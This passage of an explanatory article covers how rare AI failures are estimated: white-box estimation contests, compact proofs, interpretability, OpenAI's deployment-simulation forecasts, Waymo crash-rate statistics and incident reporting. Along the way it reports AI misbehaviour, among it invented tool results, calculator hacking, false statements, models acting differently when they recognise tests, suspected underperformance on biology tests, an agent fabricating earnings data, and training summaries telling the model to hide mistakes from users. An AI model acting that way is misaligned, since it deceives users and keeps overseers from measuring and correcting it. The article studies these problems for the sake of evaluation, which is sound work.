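where $K$ is the highest order of cumulant that the method uses. The error of sampling does not increase with depth.

Results from a public contest fit this pattern. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited people to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs by any method. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Those in the second have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

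Sampling did better in the first phase. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that a much improved form of cumulant propagation still had about eight times the squared error of a method that spreads its sample inputs very evenly. For the second phase, *Everything we tried* (504aldo) reports a score, based on squared error and computation, about 200 times better than that of sampling. 504aldo was a one-person team that had Anthropic's Claude write all the code.

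| Layers | Width | Depth divided by width | Result for cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | 256 | 1/64 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | About 200 times better |
| 8 | 256 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling with fourth-order cumulants |
| 32 | 256 | 1/8 | About 8 times worse |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two contest results were scored differently and the 32-layer case involved a stronger kind of sampling. Still, the method clearly does best when networks are wide relative to their depth.

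A more serious limitation is that all these networks had random weights. Training adjusts weights together so that many small effects combine to produce a useful result, which may make the higher-order cumulants the largest. ARC says that estimating well for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". In its earlier experiments on small language models, extrapolating from activations did worse than searching for inputs.

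The inputs were also random numbers from a known distribution. Developers could write down the input distribution exactly for a board game or a simulated robot, but for a chatbot they have only a collection of past messages.

### Proofs for small models

A heuristic estimate has no guarantee, so it can be far too low if it misses important structure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to obtain guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small language models, many to pick the largest of four numbers. Each number had 64 possible values, so there were about 17 million possible inputs.

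Running a model on every input proves its exact failure rate, but this quickly becomes impossible as models get larger. Researchers have looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. For example, a model trained to output the largest of several numbers typically gives most of its attention to that number and copies it to the output. For a group of inputs, a proof can calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. If the answer is still right in that case, it is right for every input in the group. The share of all inputs that fall in such groups is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

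Subtracting that minimum from 100% gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Unlike the rule of three, this bound has no confidence level, because it covers every input. It assumes that all inputs are equally common, although one could weight the groups differently.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and usually gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the model's mechanism gave tighter bounds.

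Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research on these networks gave no useful bound, which showed that they were incomplete.

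Larger models are harder to analyze because they contain many small deviations from any neat description. A proof has to assume that these deviations all push the output in the worst direction, so 10,000 deviations of equal size add up to 10,000 times the size of one. If they are independent and equally likely to push either way, their total is typically about 100 times the size of one. ARC's heuristic estimates can use this smaller figure, but they lack the guarantee that a proof gives.

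### How far understanding of large models reaches

Researchers are still working out what the individual parts of large language models do. Many had concluded that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they used other AI models to find combinations of neurons with clearer meanings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the results were disappointing. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to represent God could also respond to text unrelated to religion.

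In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

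A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken this as proof that neurons combine unrelated things. Cammarata found that the neuron responds to V-shaped outlines, which both kinds of picture contain, and that it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames.

Other researchers doubt the change is as large as it looks. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, a team led by Cammarata judged only about 2% of neurons readable, but the commentator thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages measure different things. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. Cammarata himself calls the language-model results preliminary.

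Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not enough to calculate a failure rate. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so between 40,000 and 80,000 would remain unexplained. A label such as "responds to legal language" also does not show how strongly a neuron affects later layers, or what happens when it is active together with thousands of others. If engineers could explain a model's behaviour on 99% of inputs, it might still fail on all of the remaining 1%, so the overall failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than they calculated.

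### From a mechanism to a frequency

We know everything about the single neuron from earlier, but its failure rate still depends on its inputs. It fails when $z$ is above 5, which happens once in 3.5 million inputs if the mean of $z$ is 0. If users send slightly different inputs that raise the mean to 0.5, the neuron fails once in 294,000 inputs, about 12 times as often, with the same weights.

ARC accepts that nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. It proposes to learn the input distribution from samples and then calculate the failure rate from the model's structure. Suppose the airline knows that $z$ follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, but doesn't know its mean. It could estimate the mean to within about 0.06 from a sample of 1,000 inputs. If the estimate were 0, the failure rate would be between about one in 4.8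 million and one in 2.5 million, with 95% confidence. An ordinary test of 1,000 inputs that found no failures would give an upper bound of 0.3%.

Almost all of this gain depends on knowing the shape of the distribution. If one message in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that always pushes $z$ above 5, the true failure rate is about 36 times the calculated rate. The sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such message. The calculation accounts for unsampled inputs, but only at the frequencies implied by the assumed distribution.

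ARC treats the model and its inputs differently because training has selected weights that make the model look good, possibly in ways that would fool a tester, while nothing has selected the facts about users in that way. This assumption about users is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for attackers.

Engineers can sometimes use knowledge from outside the network to estimate how often the condition that triggers a failure will occur. If they found the part of Hilton's model that checks for the year 2032, then, since they know when that year starts, they could predict a failure rate near zero before it and a very high one once it began.

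## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

OpenAI forecasts how often a new chatbot model will misbehave by using messages that customers sent to the model it will replace, then compares the forecasts with what happens after release. The old messages provide a large sample of what the new model will receive. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, does not require anyone to know how the model produces its replies. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reported how well the method had worked for the GPT-5 series.

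### How the simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The developer draws random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and drops the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
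5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

Each simulated conversation ends after one reply, so the method does not capture how the new model's replies affect what users write next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison can't detect the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 acceptable replies, it adds about 20 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two can match even though both are too high.

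### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

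For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. They also registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation would forecast better than simply assuming the previous model's rates.
- It would forecast better than OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.
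- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind to them, though not strictly made before release. The researchers made similar forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

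The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
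| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much less common, but it became three times as common, and the forecast rate was 21 times too low.

Most forecasts were much closer, with 15 of the 20 within a factor of two of the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the releases. However, the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low overall. They add up to 222 per 100,000, while the observed rates add up to 312.

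### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The simulation's median error was 1.5-fold, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, because many of the rates were similar for the two models. The simulation was closer than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours.

For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If the forecast is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

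$$-\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N},$$

and a lower score is better. By this measure the simulation did slightly worse on average than the previous model's rates, so the result did not support the first hypothesis (p = 0.66).

A few common behaviours largely decided this comparison, because the score penalises an error of a given factor roughly in proportion to the behaviour's rate. The simulation's loss from its poor forecast for false statements of fact was larger than its whole deficit, but its gain from its excellent forecast for tool results was almost as large as that loss. The registered baseline also listed 74 instead of 267.7 for GPT-5.2's false statements, a copying error that made the simulation look better. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected the error.

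The second baseline used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so a model's score on them is not its failure rate in ordinary traffic. The researchers converted scores into rates by fitting a line on logarithmic scales for each kind of disallowed content, but each line was fitted to only three earlier models, which is a weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line converted that score to a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and the forecast from the simulation was 12.0.

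The simulation beat this baseline for six of nine behaviours, and narrowly on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that as a confirmed result, because they found and fixed a programming error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The correction strengthened the baseline and raised the p-value from 0.006.

### Predicting which rates will rise

Before a release, a developer may care less about the exact rate of a problem than about whether the problem will get worse. For this question, the researchers compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. Any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out in this comparison.

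The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, because none of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

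Over all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with 20 correct directions against 16. A developer cannot look only at the large changes when forecasting, because nobody knows which changes will be large until after the release.

The same problem affects another of the study's comparisons. The simulation predicted the new rate more closely than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is automatic, because the previous rate's error as a forecast equals the change in the rate. That error is smaller for the behaviours that changed less, so the previous rate is harder to beat there.

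Still, a forecast that assumes rates stay the same cannot predict a change. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. A developer who can tolerate occasional large errors could reasonably use the simulation to look for large changes and rely on the previous rates when it predicts none.

### Where the errors came from

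A simulated rate can differ from the real one because users send different messages after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This second simulation used the right inputs, so any remaining gap between it and the real rate came from the simulated environment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

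$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{rate on old conversations}}{\text{rate on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}.$$

The rates on old and new conversations both come from simulations of the new model. Suppose the airline forecasts 10 invented fare rules per 100,000 messages from the old conversations and then observes 40. If a simulation on the new messages gives 20, the change in customers' messages accounts for one factor of two, and the difference between the simulated and real environments accounts for the other. If that simulation had given 80 instead, the two effects would partly cancel, because the change in messages would have raised the rate eightfold while the simulation overestimated the real rate by a factor of two.

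For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the large errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because the results of web searches and file operations depend on things outside the conversation that may have changed.

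This is encouraging for developers, who can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict their users. But GPT-5.4 replaced a fairly similar model after a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The researchers also found that rates can vary a lot from week to week for the same model. For a typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those deployments, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period, and they now think sampling the most recent ones might have worked better.

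### Finding new kinds of failure

A forecast for 20 known behaviours is of little help in predicting new ones. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT among the releases they studied, calculator hacking. Their automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. But they ran the audit in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so the result is only modest evidence that the audit would catch other new failures.

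For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of behaviour, as the third hypothesis had predicted. The threshold of about 3 in 100,000 assumes that the audit will detect any new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The calculation no longer holds if the audit can overlook a behaviour with ten clear examples.

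### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a measured failure rate wrong even if the sample is large and the grader is perfect. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as real use and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test prompts as tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.11%. If it classifies 5% of real prompts as tests, its failure rate in use will be about 0.96%, almost nine times the measured rate.

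The error can also go the other way. A model may be careless because it believes that nothing in the test is real.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model voiced suspicion of a test about 13% of the time. Researchers suppressed some of the patterns in its internal activity that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing the tests therefore explained part of its good results but not all of them, which would have been hard to establish by counting failures alone.

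Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They had a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about graders or oversight.

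| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included public and private sets of coding, mathematics and alignment problems. The model recognised them as tests mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

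The 98.9% figure shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, not that it was thinking about tests in nearly every case. The other two measures are closer to what the model considered while working, but only if it wrote its thoughts down. Together they are good evidence that simulated chats avoid most of the clues in ordinary tests, at least for GPT-5.2.

### Coding agents and newer models

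Simulation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs programs. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a developer can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated version and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI reports that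 when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself this way, the misbehaviour rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

The simulation indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of coding work. Results on ordinary chat traffic were mixed. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, describes increases in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human, and large decreases in inventing tool results and in presenting partial answers as complete. OpenAI suspected that its grader was producing more false positives on the new model, which could explain the increases.

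OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 internal coding tasks. That rate was far higher than for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor, Astra, on 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged actions of this severity in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

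The absolute rates are less certain. Sol's rate in this simulation is about half the 1 in 400 in the earlier one, although the model is the same. OpenAI had changed its categories between the two simulations, and the mix of tasks may have been different too. Comparing two models' simulated rates also cannot show whether either rate is right. To check that, OpenAI has to run the same grader on real tasks, as it did for GPT-5.4.

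Evaluation awareness was also a bigger problem in this simulation than in the chats with GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as the real ones 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers the more informative figure.

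If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the comparison would make it look better behaved than it is. OpenAI therefore looked only at tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Astra mentioned that it might be being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence either way.

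The trend continued with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports in its safety overview that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this finding and suspects that the model did worse on some tests of biological knowledge because it recognised them. The evidence is indirect and consists mainly of surprisingly weak scores. If the suspicion is right, evaluation awareness can distort measurements of what a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves.

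### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outside researchers could make similar forecasts with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They took about 100,000 conversations at random and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each.

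For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody had collected those conversations to look for such a failure.

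Some forecasts were wrong by much more than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider comparison with five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, such as inventing tool results, were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat contains little work with agents or tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

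Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty. The error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

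Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The agreement also covers only the ranking, not the failure rates. Anyone checking those rates for the other companies' models would need the companies' private records.

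### Failures too rare to simulate

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures, and extrapolating from near misses could also help. But both start from old conversations, which may not contain the situations in which a new model fails. For example, if the airline's current chatbot cannot issue refunds but the next one can, no past conversation will include a customer's reply to a wrong refund issued by the chatbot.

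## What records of deployed systems show

The operator of a deployed system can count real failures, including kinds that no simulation covered. To calculate a failure rate, the operator also needs the exposure, which is how much the system was used over the period when those failures were counted. Records of driverless cars sometimes include both crashes and miles driven, but most public records of failures by chatbots and AI agents leave out exposure.

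### How many miles are enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

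$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

At the fatality rate of human drivers, about three people would die over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

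*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles. The post argues that engineers take precautions when they build a car, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose they are already 90% confident that their cars' fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. With the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, 76 million miles without a death would make them 95% confident that the rate is below the human one. If they were only 50% confident at the start, they would need 300 million miles.

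### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had on the same streets. It includes every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published totals, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses.

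| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the top of the confidence interval for Waymo's rate is less than a sixth of the human rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

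Some outcomes are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound on its rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo's cars also had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

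The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers far fewer miles, the first 56.7 million. It sorts crashes into 11 types, using methods that Waymo also applies to its newer data. The improvement varies by type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

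This is a statistical explanation of the lower rate. These figures can be calculated without knowing how the driving network recognises a red light, and the comparison does not explain it. Waymo assembles a separate safety case, with evidence from tests and simulations, before it releases a new version, but calculating the crash rates does not depend on it.

### Building the human benchmark

Crash rates for human drivers are harder to estimate than Waymo's, because nobody records every crash or every mile people drive. Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes.

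Injury crash rates depend heavily on location. Human drivers have 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles. Across all five areas, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%.

The researchers also correct the benchmark for crashes not reported to police. By a federal estimate, these are 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74%. They do not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

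Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it has to compare that count with the rate of crashed vehicles for human drivers, not the rate of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

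Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the mileage data do not show when people drove. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, though an insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles suggests that the age difference matters little. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

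### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Driverless car companies had reported scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

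According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes passed this test. Waymo had 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

The researchers graded the crashes by reading descriptions of them, and they will have made mistakes. But human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate could equal theirs only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 Waymo crashes. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were reported.

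Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police may be part of the reason they differ.

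Streetsblog also criticises the scope of the study, because a crash rate leaves out failures such as blocking an ambulance, passing a stopped school bus or parking in a bike lane. Waymo's taxis also spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, so they look safer per mile than per passenger trip. That effect is far too small to cancel the difference in injuries. At an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one, a Waymo taxi would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced to be involved in as many injury crashes.

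IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, had 50 police-reportable crashes, and Waymo had 89, including those with a human supervisor. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts do not show whose cars crashed more often per mile. The method may not last even for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues consider reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow.

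### What a software update does to old miles

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo combines them because splitting the data into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and it says recent driving makes up most of the total because its mileage has grown so fast. Researchers have long evaluated other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, by combining several manufacturers' systems.

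The combined rate describes the whole programme, so it can hide a change in the latest version. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about seven over the next five million miles instead of three or four. The combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, well within its interval.

If Waymo didn't count miles driven by older versions, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version has fewer such crashes than human drivers. Its taxis drive millions of miles a week, so a version used by the whole fleet could reach that total within weeks. For deaths, Waymo would have to start the 275 million miles again, and it might well release another update before completing them.

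Engineers are unlikely to discard an earlier version's record, but how much it should count depends on how similar the versions are. If engineers could use a mechanistic account to show that an update changed only how the car responds to stopped school buses, they could still rely on its record at intersections. Without such an account, they need new tests or new miles, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations they never meant to affect.

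### Incident reports without a denominator

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unwanted behavior by its models, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one case, an agent that could not find some earnings figures made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. In another, an agent uploaded a file to a public website to have something to cite. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned against treating the reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

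An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to the summaries it wrote of its own work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and described the behaviour as extremely rare, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. That count alone doesn't give a failure rate, which would be 1 in 1,000 if the model had written 27,000 summaries and 1 in a million if it had written 27 million.

Another report did include a rate. During training, some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries with instructions for the model to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user when it continued the task. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from Sol's training, about eight times the 0.27% detected in those from GPT-6 Astra's.

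Those percentages are much more informative than the other counts, but they are not failure rates for ordinary use. They come from training, where the tasks may differ from those that customers set. They are also rates per summary, and a rate per task would be higher. If each task had 20 independent summaries, 35% of Sol's tasks and 5% of Astra's would include at least one such instruction.

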